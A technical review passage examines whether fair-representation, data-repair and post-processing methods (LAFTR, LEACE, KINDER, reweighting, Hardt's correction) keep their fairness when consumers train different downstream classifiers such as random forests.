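Training an encoder against an adversary can also give different results from run to run. Knobbout (2022), in *Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking*, attributes this to the adversary's training signal. When the adversary predicts the sensitive attribute poorly, its error is large, so the encoder changes a lot but in an uninformative direction. When the adversary predicts it well, the signal is informative but weak, so the encoder barely changes.

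His remedy, dampening, measures how much better the adversary is than always guessing the larger group:

dampening = (adversary's accuracy − guessing accuracy) / (1 − guessing accuracy)

The dampening value is set to zero if the adversary does worse than chance. With two equally sized groups and an adversary that is right 60% of the time, it is 0.2. When the value is near 0, the adversary has little effect on the encoder, which gives the adversary time to learn. When it is near 1, the adversary almost stops learning while the encoder catches up.

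Knobbout combined this with stacking and tested it on two tasks that have nothing to do with demographics. In one, the encoder had to hide which handwritten digits were eights, and in the other, whether a film review was positive. After training, he fitted new probes to predict the hidden attribute and repeated everything ten times. Lower accuracy is better here:

| Method | Eights, logistic regression | Eights, neural network | Reviews, logistic regression | Reviews, neural network |
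|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| No adversary | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Plain adversarial training | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.95 ± 0.01 | 0.68 ± 0.12 | 0.69 ± 0.12 |
| Dampening, one encoder | 0.91 ± 0.01 | 0.98 ± 0.01 | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.61 ± 0.04 |
| Dampening, three stacked encoders | 0.91 ± 0.00 | 0.93 ± 0.02 | 0.53 ± 0.03 | 0.53 ± 0.03 |

On the reviews, the results of plain adversarial training varied widely. A producer who trained one encoder could easily have ended up with a probe accuracy of 0.56 or 0.80. Used as classifiers, those probes would have gaps of 0.12 and 0.60. The stacked and dampened method gave much more consistent results.

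On the digits, with one dampened encoder, logistic regression did little better than guessing the attribute, while a neural network recovered it almost as well as without an adversary. Adding two more encoders lowered the network's score from 0.98 to 0.93 and made no difference to logistic regression. This supports the idea behind stacking, but Knobbout did not test random forests or any of the usual fairness datasets.

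Evidence from fairness data also suggests that adversarial methods can be unstable. *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) ran them five times per setting on Adult and COMPAS. A variant that learns a perturbation had a much smaller spread of outcomes than the regular methods, although the best accuracy at each level of fairness was similar. *FFB*, which covers 45,079 runs of various methods, found that adversarial debiasing, in which the adversary sees only a classifier's predictions, was unstable and hard to control. But LAFTR had the most stable fairness during training of all the methods compared, so some adversarial methods are less prone to instability than others.

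Results for LAFTR still differ widely between research groups. In *MMD-B-Fair*, Deka and Sutherland (2023) reported that neural networks recovered the sensitive attribute from LAFTR representations with 100% accuracy, averaged over ten random seeds, even when the adversary had a large weight. In the original LAFTR experiment on Heritage Health, a new network had barely beaten guessing. Deka and Sutherland report the same result for FCRL, which had done best in the tests by Gupta and colleagues. Implementation details evidently matter a lot, so a consumer cannot tell from a method's name which outcome to expect.

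Random seeds can change fairness results even without an adversary. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which changing only the seed had a large effect on the fairness of language models. This makes the small standard deviations in the 2021 table less reassuring. Kenfack and colleagues do not say whether they trained a new encoder for each fold. If they trained only one, the deviations reflect differences between the folds and the downstream classifiers, but not the variation from retraining the encoder.

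Researchers have tried several ways around the problem. *Null-sampling for Interpretable and Fair Representations* (2020) warns that an encoder may learn to elude its adversary instead of removing the information, and uses a varied set of adversaries, some of which restart at random during training. Kenfack and colleagues ended their 2021 paper by calling stable training an important unsolved issue. *Learning Fair Representations through Uniformly Distributed Sensitive Attributes* (2022), by Kenfack, Ramírez Rivera and colleagues, drops the adversary and trains the encoder alongside a network that tries to predict a version of the sensitive attribute with randomly flipped values.

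They also tested whether applying this treatment at two levels works better than applying it at one. On Adult, the equalized odds gap (here the sum of the two differences) fell from 0.120 to 0.085, and the equal opportunity gap fell from 0.093 to 0.024. The demographic parity gap, the measure on which stacking had seemed so effective in 2021, barely changed, from 0.090 to 0.089. Their downstream fairness tests used logistic regression but not random forests.

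A more recent approach trains the adversary after the encoder instead of against it. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) train a candidate encoder, then train a separate adversary on its fixed output and measure the resulting gap on data that neither has seen. If the gap might exceed the chosen limit, the method releases no representation. This protects users of the representation from an unlucky training run, but the guarantee still assumes that the adversary is close to the best possible one.

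## Removing linear correlation: enough for linear models, not for trees

A simpler family of methods avoids the instability of adversarial training by using no adversary. These methods subtract the part of each feature that varies linearly with the sensitive attribute S, and they give the same result every time. The transformed features have exactly zero correlation with S in the data used to calculate that part. However, zero correlation is much weaker than independence, and many classifiers can exploit the dependence that remains.

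### Subtracting what S predicts

He, Burghardt and Lerman (2019), in *Learning Fair and Interpretable Representations via Linear Orthogonalization*, treat each column of a table as a vector with one entry per person. They first subtract each column's average from its entries. If x is a feature and p is the sensitive attribute, the debiased feature is

r = x − ((x · p) / (p · p)) × p

The dot product x · p multiplies the two columns entry by entry and adds up the results. The vector r is the projection of x onto the space of columns that have no correlation with p. It is also the residual of a linear regression, the part of the feature that remains after predicting it from S. With several sensitive attributes, the method converts them into perpendicular vectors of length one, p̄₁, p̄₂, …, and computes r = (I − Σᵢ p̄ᵢp̄ᵢᵀ) x. The method then releases r + λ(x − r), where λ = 0 removes all the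 correlation and λ = 1 returns the original feature.

When S has two values, the formula moves both groups to the same average. If men work 42 hours a week on average and women 36, with equal numbers of each, the method subtracts 3 from every man's hours and adds 3 to every woman's. The average correlation between debiased and original features is at least 0.993. Processing the Adult dataset takes less than 200 milliseconds. Fairlearn, an open-source fairness library, offers the same kind of transformation, called Correlation Remover, which researchers have since tested with boosted trees.

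He, Burghardt and Lerman present the debiased features as suitable for many types of model, including linear regression, random forests and neural networks. Their proof covers only linear regression, whose predictions are uncorrelated with S, and they acknowledge that the method does not guarantee fair predictions from every model. To test the others, they trained five classifiers on fully debiased data and then tried to predict S from each classifier's output probabilities, using a neural network and a random forest and reporting whichever did better:

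| Downstream classifier | German Credit, accuracy | German Credit, accuracy at predicting S | Adult, accuracy | Adult, accuracy at predicting S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess the larger class or group | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| AdaBoost (boosting) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Random forest | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
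| Support vector machine (NuSVM) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

On Adult, the outputs of the random forest and the support vector machine predicted S more accurately than guessing did. For the forest, accuracy rose from 0.67 to 0.72, which is possible only if some rule based on its probabilities treats the two groups differently, with a demographic parity gap of at least about 0.15. The outputs of the neural network and AdaBoost did not predict S better than guessing, so nonlinear models do not always exploit the information about S that remains after linear correlation is removed.

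Scores equal to the guessing rate are weak evidence of fairness, as the three researchers point out, because one group is much larger than the other. It is also unclear which attribute S was. The paper names age as the sensitive attribute for Adult, but 0.67 is the share of men in that dataset.

Even logistic regression was not perfectly fair after full debiasing. In a synthetic test with two features, one group initially made up 76.2% of the people who received one prediction and 36.5% of those who received the other. Debiasing brought these shares much closer, to 62.7% and 52.9%, but lowered accuracy from 0.870 to 0.811.

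### How debiasing can add information about S

The producer needs each person's value of S both to fit the formula and to transform new records. Using S in the transformation can make it easier to recover. For example, a yes-or-no column might be 1 for 40% of men and 20% of women, and 0 for everyone else. With equal numbers of men and women, the best guess of sex from this column is right 60% of the time. To equalise the averages, the method subtracts 0.1 from every man's value and adds 0.1 to every woman's. Men now have −0.1 or 0.9, and women have 0.1 or 1.1. The correlation with sex is zero, but each of the four values belongs to only one sex, so a small decision tree can identify everyone's sex from this column.

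Most of the 104 features in the Adult experiment are yes-or-no columns, because researchers usually turn each category of a variable such as occupation into its own column. The forest's score of 0.72 therefore probably understates what the released data reveal. That forest was predicting income, but a malicious consumer could train one to predict S directly.

*Oracle leace*, a post from EleutherAI, a research group that develops erasure methods, describes the same problem for a transformation that uses each record's true value of S. It advises against training deep neural networks on the output because nonlinear models may be able to extract more information from it than from the original data.

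### What LEACE guarantees

The standard version of the group's method avoids this problem. *LEACE* (2023), by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, needs S only for fitting. Its name is short for least-squares concept erasure, and its main use is on the internal representations of neural networks. From the fitting data, the producer calculates the average record μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary together. Each record x then becomes

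r(x) = x − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Σ^(−1/2) first transforms the centred data so that the features are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1. P then keeps only the direction in which the two groups' averages differ, and Σ^(1/2) converts this component back to the original scale before it is subtracted. Of all affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant) that equalise the group averages, this one makes the smallest mean squared change to the data. The largest possible demographic parity gap can rise when a transformation uses S, but not here, because the output depends only on x.

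If the groups have the same average record, no linear predictor of S can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss on an average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their losses. The logistic loss, the hinge loss of support vector machines and squared error are all convex. The proof starts with any linear predictor and replaces each person's score with the average score in their group. This cannot raise the expected loss, because the loss is convex. Since the groups have the same average record, a linear predictor gives them the same average score, so the replacement is a constant predictor.

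The guarantee does not cover accuracy, because the share of wrong guesses is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues also prove that every linear predictor satisfies a form of demographic parity, defined as equal average scores across groups. Even with equal averages, a bank that approves everyone above a cut-off can approve the groups at different rates.

Even for linear models, the guarantee has limits. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that it holds for the data used to fit the method and does not automatically extend to new records. It also does not cover equalized odds. When Belrose and colleagues erased gender from representations of biographies, a profession classifier's gender gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. After they refitted the classifier to the erased data, the gap rose to 0.158. The higher figure is more relevant to consumers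 because they train their own classifiers on the data they receive.

He, Li and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable when S and the label are associated. Suppose the averages match within each label, so that in every group the average record is a₁ for people with a positive label and a₀ for the rest. If a share π of a group has a positive label, the group's overall average is πa₁ + (1 − π)a₀. Two groups with different values of π can have the same overall average only if a₁ = a₀, and then the records don't help a linear model predict the label. On chest X-rays labelled for a collapsed lung, LEACE left the presence of a chest tube detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

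### Four points that defeat zero correlation

Suppose a representation has two features, each 0 or 1, and the two groups are the same size. Half of group 0 has (0, 0) and half has (1, 1). Half of group 1 has (0, 1) and half has (1, 0). The label Y is 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so neither feature is correlated with S. The geometric method and LEACE would both return these data unchanged.

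| Features | Group | Share with Y = 1 | Logistic regression's probability | Depth-two tree | Accept only (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 20% | 0.5 | Reject | Reject |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 20% | 0.5 | Reject | Accept |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | Accept | Reject |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 80% | 0.5 | Accept | Reject |

Logistic regression finds no trend in either feature, so it learns a constant. Everyone gets the same decision, the demographic parity gap is 0, and the accuracy is 50%. A decision tree can test the first feature and then the second, which recovers the group exactly. It accepts all of group 1 and none of group 0, so its gap is 1 and its accuracy is 80%. A tree that stops whenever a single split brings no improvement could miss the pattern, but the trees in a random forest usually keep splitting.

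Some linear rules are unfair here too. A rule that accepts people whose two features add up to more than 1.5 accepts only those with (1, 1). They make up half of group 0 and none of group 1, so the gap in acceptance rates is 0.5. As a predictor of S, this rule has a balanced accuracy of 0.75. This does not contradict the LEACE guarantee, because the sum of the features averages 1 in both groups and the gap appears only when the cut-off is applied. Logistic regression would not learn this rule when predicting Y, but it could with a different label. For example, if the two features recorded whether someone has a job and whether they have savings, and a lender wanted to predict who has both, logistic regression would accept exactly the people with (1, 1).

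Linear removal can still help with deep models. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel et al., 2022) found that its linear method reduced bias in the output layers of deep, nonlinear classifiers. A likely reason is that a deep network usually ends with a linear classifier, so a linear method suits its last layer. A random forest trained on the same layer does not share that advantage.

### Projecting in a larger space

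Adding nonlinear features before removing the correlation would expose the pattern in the example. One such feature, cos(π(z₁ + z₂)), equals 1 for everyone in group 0 and −1 for everyone in group 1. Kernel methods use many such features at once. A kernel measures the similarity between two records as a dot product in a larger feature space, so linear operations in that space correspond to nonlinear ones on the original data.

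*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, November 2026) approximates this space by computing the cosines of 128 to 1,024 randomly weighted sums of the features. It then averages the cosines for each group and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. Higher-order versions also remove directions in which the groups' covariances or higher moments differ. The downstream model receives the projected cosines.

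Equalising the averages is not enough even in the larger space, as the four points show. Let a and b be the lifted points of group 0, and c and d those of group 1. The projection removes the direction a + b − c − d, so afterwards a + b = c + d. The points then form a parallelogram with each group on opposite corners, as before. A linear model in the new space can no longer find a trend, but a more flexible model can still separate the groups. Removing the covariance differences as well would collapse all four points into one, which is fair but destroys the first feature, even though that feature alone contains no information about S.

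An experiment on tweets by Mogharabin and colleagues, with dialect as the sensitive attribute, shows the same weakness. They measured the remaining dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a kernel-based measure, scaled to equal 1 before projection. Removing differences in averages reduced it only to 0.975. Also removing differences in covariances reduced it to 0.687, and including third moments reduced it to 0.433. The paper says its guarantee holds for any downstream model, but full independence from S is guaranteed only if the chosen averages and moments determine the whole distribution.

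The KINDER experiments tested linear classifiers and neural networks as downstream models, but not random forests or boosted trees. For sentiment prediction on the tweets, KINDER reduced the largest gap in true positive rates for any class from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points, while the gap with LEACE was 26.3. Results on hospital records were less stable. In one run of a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care, the race gap (an average of four fairness measures) fell from 23.2 to 15.4 points. Averaged over three random seeds, the gap rose from 20.6 to 22.1, with a standard deviation of 8.3 after treatment.

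Belrose and colleagues note in *LEACE* that erasure with one kernel does not carry over to predictors that use another. In *FAIRSPLIT*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) train with a Gaussian kernel that can in principle detect any kind of dependence. However, they prove a bound only on the difference in average scores for a linear classifier trained together with the encoder, and this bound does not cover a forest that a consumer trains later.

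### Matching whole distributions

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, September 2026) aims to make the groups' entire distributions equal. A classifier first predicts each record's group. The method then rotates the data and, for each feature, replaces every value with its rank within the predicted group, converted to a position on a standard bell curve. For example, the median of each predicted group becomes 0. Repeating these steps moves both groups towards the same bell-shaped distribution. If the group predictions were perfect and the process ran for long enough, no classifier of any type could tell the groups apart.

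In practice, some group predictions are wrong, and the method then applies the wrong group's conversion. Saillenfest shows that these errors prevent exact convergence, so the practical version has no guarantee that holds for every classifier. In tests on text representations, however, new neural networks predicted the sensitive attribute no better than always guessing the larger group.

The downstream classifiers were also neural networks. On biographies, the demographic parity gap fell from 0.572 to 0.391, and accuracy at predicting occupation fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. On tweets with race as the sensitive attribute, the gap fell from 0.269 to 0.086 and accuracy from 75.8% to 71.0%. An earlier method, KRaM, did better on the tweets, with a gap of 0.006 and an accuracy of 73.1%. Because gaps remained, the classifiers' decisions still carried some information about the groups. Saillenfest did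 not test random forests or boosted trees, which could find patterns that the neural networks missed.

### When debiasing makes a linear classifier worse

Debiased features can also fail with simple classifiers. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, reported such a failure in October. They used image features from CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in the same space, without retraining it. The task, UrbanCars, is to classify vehicles into two types. In the training images, each type usually appears with a particular background and a particular object, and a classifier may rely on these instead of the vehicle. The team applied several debiasing methods to the features and trained a logistic regression on the results:

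| Features | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP features | 81.18% | 38.71% |
| PRISM-mini | 73.79% | 11.29% |
| RoboShot | 72.40% | 8.06% |
| FairerCLIP | 50.81% | 8.06% |
| PRISM | 61.49% | 3.23% |
| Mertia and colleagues' own method | 90.59% | 81.18% |

Worst-group accuracy here is the lowest accuracy among groups of images whose background and object are both unusual for the vehicle. The percentages are consistent with a group of 62 images, of which the classifier got 24 right with the original features and between 2 and 7 right after any one of the four existing methods was applied.

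Worst-group accuracy requires true labels and describes performance in a single group, while the demographic parity gap needs no labels and compares two groups. A classifier that gives every image the same answer has a parity gap of zero but a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A perfect classifier can still have a large parity gap if one vehicle type is more common against one background. The UrbanCars result therefore shows that debiasing can reduce a linear classifier's accuracy on unusual cases, but not that it increases parity gaps.

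One cause is that PRISM, PRISM-mini and RoboShot rely on a language model to suggest what the bias might be. When the team gave the two PRISM methods the correct descriptions, accuracy rose to 17.74% for PRISM and 20.97% for PRISM-mini, still well below 38.71%. Mertia and colleagues think the directions for background and object overlap (cosine similarity 0.58), so removing one leaves part of the other for the classifier to use. Their own method is also a linear map, but they train it with the vehicle labels, which a producer who does not know the consumer's task would not have. PRISM did help on a face dataset with only one misleading attribute, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 78.00% to 83.20% when 0.5% of the training images broke the pattern.

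Even with simple classifiers, the same debiasing method can help one and harm another. On UrbanCars, FairerCLIP, a kernel method, raised worst-group accuracy from 0% to 58.06% when the classifier assigned each image to the class with the most similar text description. With logistic regression, it lowered worst-group accuracy from 38.71% to 8.06%.

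## Repaired data paired with different classifiers, and the alternative of correcting each classifier

An older group of methods, known as pre-processing, repairs or reweights the training data instead of encoding it, so columns such as hours worked stay readable. Like fair representations, these methods are meant to work with any classifier. Islam, Fariha and colleagues tested this in *Through the Data Management Lens* (2022) by pairing several of them with five types of classifier. They ran the same test on post-processing, which leaves the data alone and corrects the decisions of each trained classifier.

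### How repair and reweighting change the data

The simplest method, by Kamiran and Calders, gives each training record a weight that depends only on its group and its label, Y:

weight = P(S) × P(Y) / P(S, Y)

The numerator is how common that combination would be if the label were independent of the sensitive attribute, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the full Adult dataset, high-income women get a weight of 2.19 and high-income men get 0.79, while low-income women get 0.85 and low-income men get 1.09. After weighting, 24% of each sex has a high income. Islam and colleagues use the weights as sampling probabilities to draw a new training set, so the method also works with learners that don't accept weights, such as nearest neighbours.

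Reweighting doesn't change the features, so a person's record still reveals their sex as clearly as before. The method relies on the classifier's decisions following the balanced labels. How closely they do so depends on the learner and on the people it later classifies, whose data isn't reweighted.

Feldman and colleagues' repair works on one column at a time. It finds a person's rank within their own group and replaces their value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. If the 75th percentile of weekly hours is 40 for women and 48 for men, people at that rank in either group get 44. Each repaired column then has the same distribution in both groups, a stronger condition than zero correlation. But combinations of columns can still differ between groups. The repair fails on the same four-point example as linear methods do, because each feature in it is 0 or 1 equally often in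 both groups, so the repair would leave the data unchanged.

Optimized pre-processing, by Calmon and colleagues, randomly changes both features and labels, using probabilities computed in advance. It changes the overall distribution as little as possible while bringing the two groups' rates of positive labels close together and limiting how far any single record can move. Islam and colleagues found that its running time rises steeply with the number of columns.

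Unlike adversarial encoders such as LAFTR, these three methods are not designed to remove all information about group membership. Reweighting and optimized pre-processing target the link between group and label, and Feldman's repair targets individual columns. The outcome therefore depends on which of the remaining information the consumer's chosen learner uses.

### Five classifiers on Adult

Islam and colleagues used a logistic regression, a support vector machine, a random forest of 40 trees, a nearest-neighbour classifier with 33 neighbours, and a neural network with one hidden layer of 20 units. They chose each classifier's settings for accuracy on the original data, then trained it on the output of each pre-processing method. The balance between accuracy and fairness varied significantly from one classifier to another with pre-processing, but only slightly with post-processing.

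The paper shows these results in charts, without a table of values. A separate experiment suggests that the variation is not just chance. Most methods' results hardly changed over ten random splits of Adult, with logistic regression as the classifier for the pre- and post-processing methods.

They advise tuning the settings separately for each classifier and each repaired dataset. They had not done this themselves, which may explain some of the variation. But the advice undermines the main attraction of pre-processing, which is that consumers of the repaired data were not supposed to have to work on fairness themselves. To tune a classifier for fairness, they need to know the sensitive attribute for a sample of people, choose a fairness measure and check the results.

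*A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a larger comparison, reached a similar conclusion. It applied 17 methods, including pre- and post-processing, to eight prediction tasks. How well the methods worked depended on the model as well as on the task, the protected attribute and the choice of metrics. They significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases, and in 25% they made both fairness and predictive performance worse.

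### Logistic regression and random forests disagree in both directions

Badran, Côté and colleagues (2022) reported results for two learners in *Can Ensembling Pre-processing Algorithms Lead to Better Machine Learning Fairness?* They applied three methods, including the prototype method that Zemel and colleagues introduced in 2013, to three datasets. Sex was the sensitive attribute, and they averaged the results over ten random splits. The table shows the lower of the two groups' acceptance rates divided by the higher, so 1 means equal rates and anything below 0.8 breaks the 80% rule.

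| Pre-processing | Adult, logistic regression | Adult, random forest | COMPAS, logistic regression | COMPAS, random forest | German Credit, logistic regression | German Credit, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.860 | 0.821 |
| Reweighting | 0.686 | 0.732 | 0.863 | 0.900 | 0.942 | 0.873 |
| Prototypes (2013) | 0.891 | 0.887 | 0.963 | 0.976 | 0.862 | 0.856 |
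| Optimized pre-processing | 0.424 | 0.788 | 0.784 | 0.869 | 0.863 | 0.821 |

The two classifiers differ most with optimized pre-processing on Adult, where the forest nearly satisfies the 80% rule and the logistic regression falls far short. A more flexible learner is therefore not always the greater risk, although forests were the less fair of the two with LAFTR and linear debiasing. The forest also did better on COMPAS with all three methods, but its ratio was higher to begin with. The differences on German Credit are hard to interpret because the dataset is small.

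The prototype method gave almost the same ratio with both learners on Adult. The 2013 experiments trained only linear models, so this result is useful evidence that the method's effect can carry over to forests. However, the representation may have kept little information that the classifiers could use to predict income. Badran and colleagues measured predictive quality with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the classifier finds. Both learners scored 0.404. A classifier that predicts a high income for everybody would score about 0.39 and have a perfect ratio of 1.

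The starting point on Adult is also unusual. A ratio of zero means the untreated models predicted a high income for almost no women. In the experiments by Islam and colleagues, an untreated logistic regression had a ratio of 0.27 and a better F1 score (0.63, compared with 0.48), so its input was probably more informative.

Badran and colleagues also combined the three methods by training a classifier on each version of the data and taking a majority vote. On Adult, this gave a ratio of 0.697 with logistic regression and 0.540 with random forests, both worse than the prototype method alone. The combination was less fair with forests, even though optimized pre-processing alone was much fairer with forests than with logistic regression.

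Reweighting hospital data improved fairness more with logistic regression than with a random forest. Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, used 3,192 psychiatric admissions to predict whether a patient would receive benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, after the first two weeks. Reweighting by sex raised the ratio from 0.793 to 0.869 with logistic regression but only from 0.796 to 0.830 with the random forest. The difference between men's and women's rates of positive predictions shrank by 0.043 with logistic regression and 0.013 with the random forest. Balanced accuracy hardly changed with either learner.

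Even two classifiers of the same type can respond differently to the same repair method. In *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, Biswas and Rajan (2020) applied each of seven bias mitigation methods to models that users had published on Kaggle, a data science website. Eight of the models predicted income on the Adult dataset, and their results are reported with race as the sensitive attribute. Feldman's repair reduced bias for the logistic regression and one of the two random forests, but not for the other forest, the four boosted ensembles or the single decision tree. Reweighting reduced bias for all eight. A test with one forest is therefore weak evidence about forests in general, since their settings can also matter.

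### Altering data with one network and training another

Sohn, Lin and Song (2026), in *Task-tailored Pre-processing*, ask when fairness carries over from the producer's classifier to a consumer's. They argue that making the data independent of the sensitive attribute is often stricter than necessary, since predictions cannot depend on the attribute more strongly than the data do. Their method trains a network to alter records so that a classifier trained on them is accurate and its predictions depend little on group membership. The producer limits how much the features, and optionally the labels, can change. The method only requires the predictions for one task to be fair, so it does not protect against a consumer who sets out to discriminate.

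They measure dependence with the Hirschfeld–Gebelein–Rényi (HGR) correlation, which is the highest possible correlation between any function of the predictions and any function of the sensitive attribute. It is zero only if the two are independent. They count a fall in this correlation as an improvement in fairness.

Their theorem rests on two main assumptions. The first is that the producer's family of models includes every function the consumer's model could learn. A sufficiently large neural network approximately satisfies this for continuous models. The second, known as the Lipschitz condition, is that a small change in a record can change the model's score only by a limited amount. Trees can violate it because their output jumps at each split, as Sohn and colleagues acknowledge. Under these assumptions,

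consumer's improvement ≥ producer's improvement − D − √(2 − 2ρ) − C

D is how much more unfair the producer's classifier was than the consumer's on the original data, and ρ is the HGR correlation between the two classifiers' predictions on the altered data. C increases with the permitted changes to the data and with the performance difference between the two classifiers on the original data. It decreases as the producer gives fairness more weight.

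The square root makes this guarantee weak. Even if the two classifiers' predictions have a correlation of 0.98, the square root term subtracts 0.2. On Adult, the correlation between sex and high income is about 0.21, so a classifier that reproduced the true labels could improve by at most that much. The bound would then guarantee almost no improvement, although the actual improvement could be much larger.

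For tabular data, the team tested the method on Adult and two ACS tasks, using random forests, nearest neighbours, neural networks, gradient boosting and a support vector machine with extra nonlinear features. The method generally gave slightly better combinations of accuracy and fairness than its competitors, but some learners benefited more than others. The results generally became more consistent when the team left out gradient boosting, which they describe as substantially violating the Lipschitz condition.

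On the task of predicting public health insurance coverage, with disability as the sensitive attribute, the unfairness score was the sum of how far each group's rate of positive predictions deviated from the overall rate, as a proportion of that rate. The original data gave scores of 0.94 for the forest and 1.07 for the neural network. After treatment, the standard deviation of the score across the five learners was 0.13 at the setting that allowed the largest changes and about 0.29 at the other two, where a consumer's choice of learner still made a considerable difference.

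The image experiment tested whether the effect would hold with a different network. The task was to predict whether a person in a photograph had blond hair, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Sohn and colleagues altered the photographs using ResNet18, a standard image classifier, then trained a version of ResNet18 with half as many filters per layer on the altered photographs. They compared their method with FAAP, a 2022 method that alters images to make an already trained classifier fairer without changing the classifier itself. Their own method keeps retraining the classifier as the images change.

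The scores below measure violations of equalized odds by adding up how far each group's rates of correct predictions deviate from the overall rates, again as proportions. The original photographs scored 0.389 with the full network and 0.342 with the smaller one. The table shows the reductions, with standard errors, so a negative number means the predictions became less fair.

| Method | Permitted change to images | Reduction with the full network | Reduction with the smaller network |
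|---|---|---|---|
| Sohn and colleagues | 0.010 | 0.117 ± 0.038 | 0.229 ± 0.034 |
| FAAP | 0.010 | 0.190 ± 0.043 | about 0 ± 0.075 |
| Sohn and colleagues | 0.015 | 0.207 ± 0.043 | 0.231 ± 0.039 |
| FAAP | 0.015 | 0.160 ± 0.030 | −0.067 ± 0.079 |

FAAP made the first network fairer but did not meaningfully improve fairness in the second. The larger network can represent every function the smaller one can, so the theorem's first assumption held, but it was not enough on its own. Altering data to make one fixed classifier fairer can exploit peculiarities of that classifier that another does not share.

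The comparison somewhat disadvantages FAAP, whose developers designed it for classifiers already in use, not for producing training data. Sohn and colleagues also used their own implementation of FAAP. Sohn and colleagues' method passed the test, but the two networks had the same basic design, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a consumer extracted features from the photographs and trained a random forest on them.

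### Correcting the decisions instead

Post-processing avoids the problem of transfer because it adjusts the decisions of the classifier that the consumer uses. The correction for equalized odds that Hardt and colleagues proposed in 2016 needs only those decisions, each person's group and a sample with true labels, so it can be applied to a logistic regression or a random forest.

Suppose a bank's classifier accepts 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 0, and 60% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in group 1. The correction can leave group 1 alone and randomly change some decisions in group 0. If the bank approves 73.3% of the people in group 0 whom the classifier accepted and 6.7% of those it rejected, it approves 60% of repayers (0.8 × 0.733 + 0.2 × 0.067) and 20% of defaulters (0.2 × 0.733 + 0.8 × 0.067), the same rates as in group 1. If the bank later changes its classifier, it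 only has to measure the rates again and recalculate the probabilities.

In this example, the bank achieves equality by making worse decisions about group 0, which lowers accuracy. Islam and colleagues reported that post-processing was on average 2–5% less accurate than other methods aimed at the same fairness measure. These are some of their results for Adult, averaged over five-fold cross-validation. The ratio is again the lower acceptance rate divided by the higher one, and the last column shows how often changing only a person's recorded sex would change the decision.

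| Method, with logistic regression | Accuracy | Ratio of acceptance rates | Decisions that depend on recorded sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 0.27 | 7% |
| Reweighting | 77% | 0.79 | 0% |
| Feldman's repair | 79% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Optimized pre-processing | 75% | 0.89 | 0% |
| LAFTR | 79% | 0.95 | 5% |
| Reject option (post-processing) | 76% | 0.95 | 7% |
| Hardt's correction (post-processing) | 78% | 0.97 | 35% |

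Reject option, by Kamiran, Karim and colleagues, changes only the classifier's least certain decisions. It accepts everyone in the disadvantaged group whose decision was uncertain and rejects everyone in the other group whose decision was uncertain. It is one point less accurate than reweighting, but its acceptance rates are much more equal, and it does better than optimized pre-processing on both measures. LAFTR is three points more accurate than reject option at the same ratio of acceptance rates, which fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that LAFTR does well with logistic regression. So part of the apparent loss of accuracy from post-processing may come from comparing methods that reach different levels of fairness.

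In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) identified this as one of two common errors. The other is comparing methods that start from different underlying models, so that a better model looks like a better fairness method. Their remedy, unprocessing, roughly reverses post-processing by removing the fairness adjustment from a finished model, so that researchers can compare the underlying models on equal terms. In their thousands of evaluations on tabular datasets, no other method they could feasibly test achieved a better combination of accuracy and equalized error rates than post-processing.

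The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Islam and colleagues compared single versions of each method, mostly built on logistic regression, while Cruz and Hardt compared the best results at each level of fairness. Post-processing benefits from Cruz and Hardt's approach because it can start from the most accurate classifier of any type. The post-processing implementation that Islam and colleagues used also performed poorly. On Adult, it lowered accuracy by six points, yet the larger of the two differences in error rates rose from 0.09 to 0.10.

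The setting also matters. In Biswas and Rajan's tests, reject option reduced bias most for three of the eight Adult models. For two of them, accuracy fell from about 87% to about 81%. For the third, a logistic regression, it fell from 84.5% to 26.1%, roughly what a classifier would score by predicting a high income for everybody. Reweighting reduced bias most for three other models and lowered their accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

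### Who can apply the correction

Post-processing usually requires the consumer to know each applicant's group when making the decision. A lender may not collect that information or may not be allowed to use it. With Hardt's correction, changing only the recorded sex would have altered 35% of decisions on Adult, and changing only the recorded race would have altered 47% on COMPAS, although some of those changes come from the random replacements.

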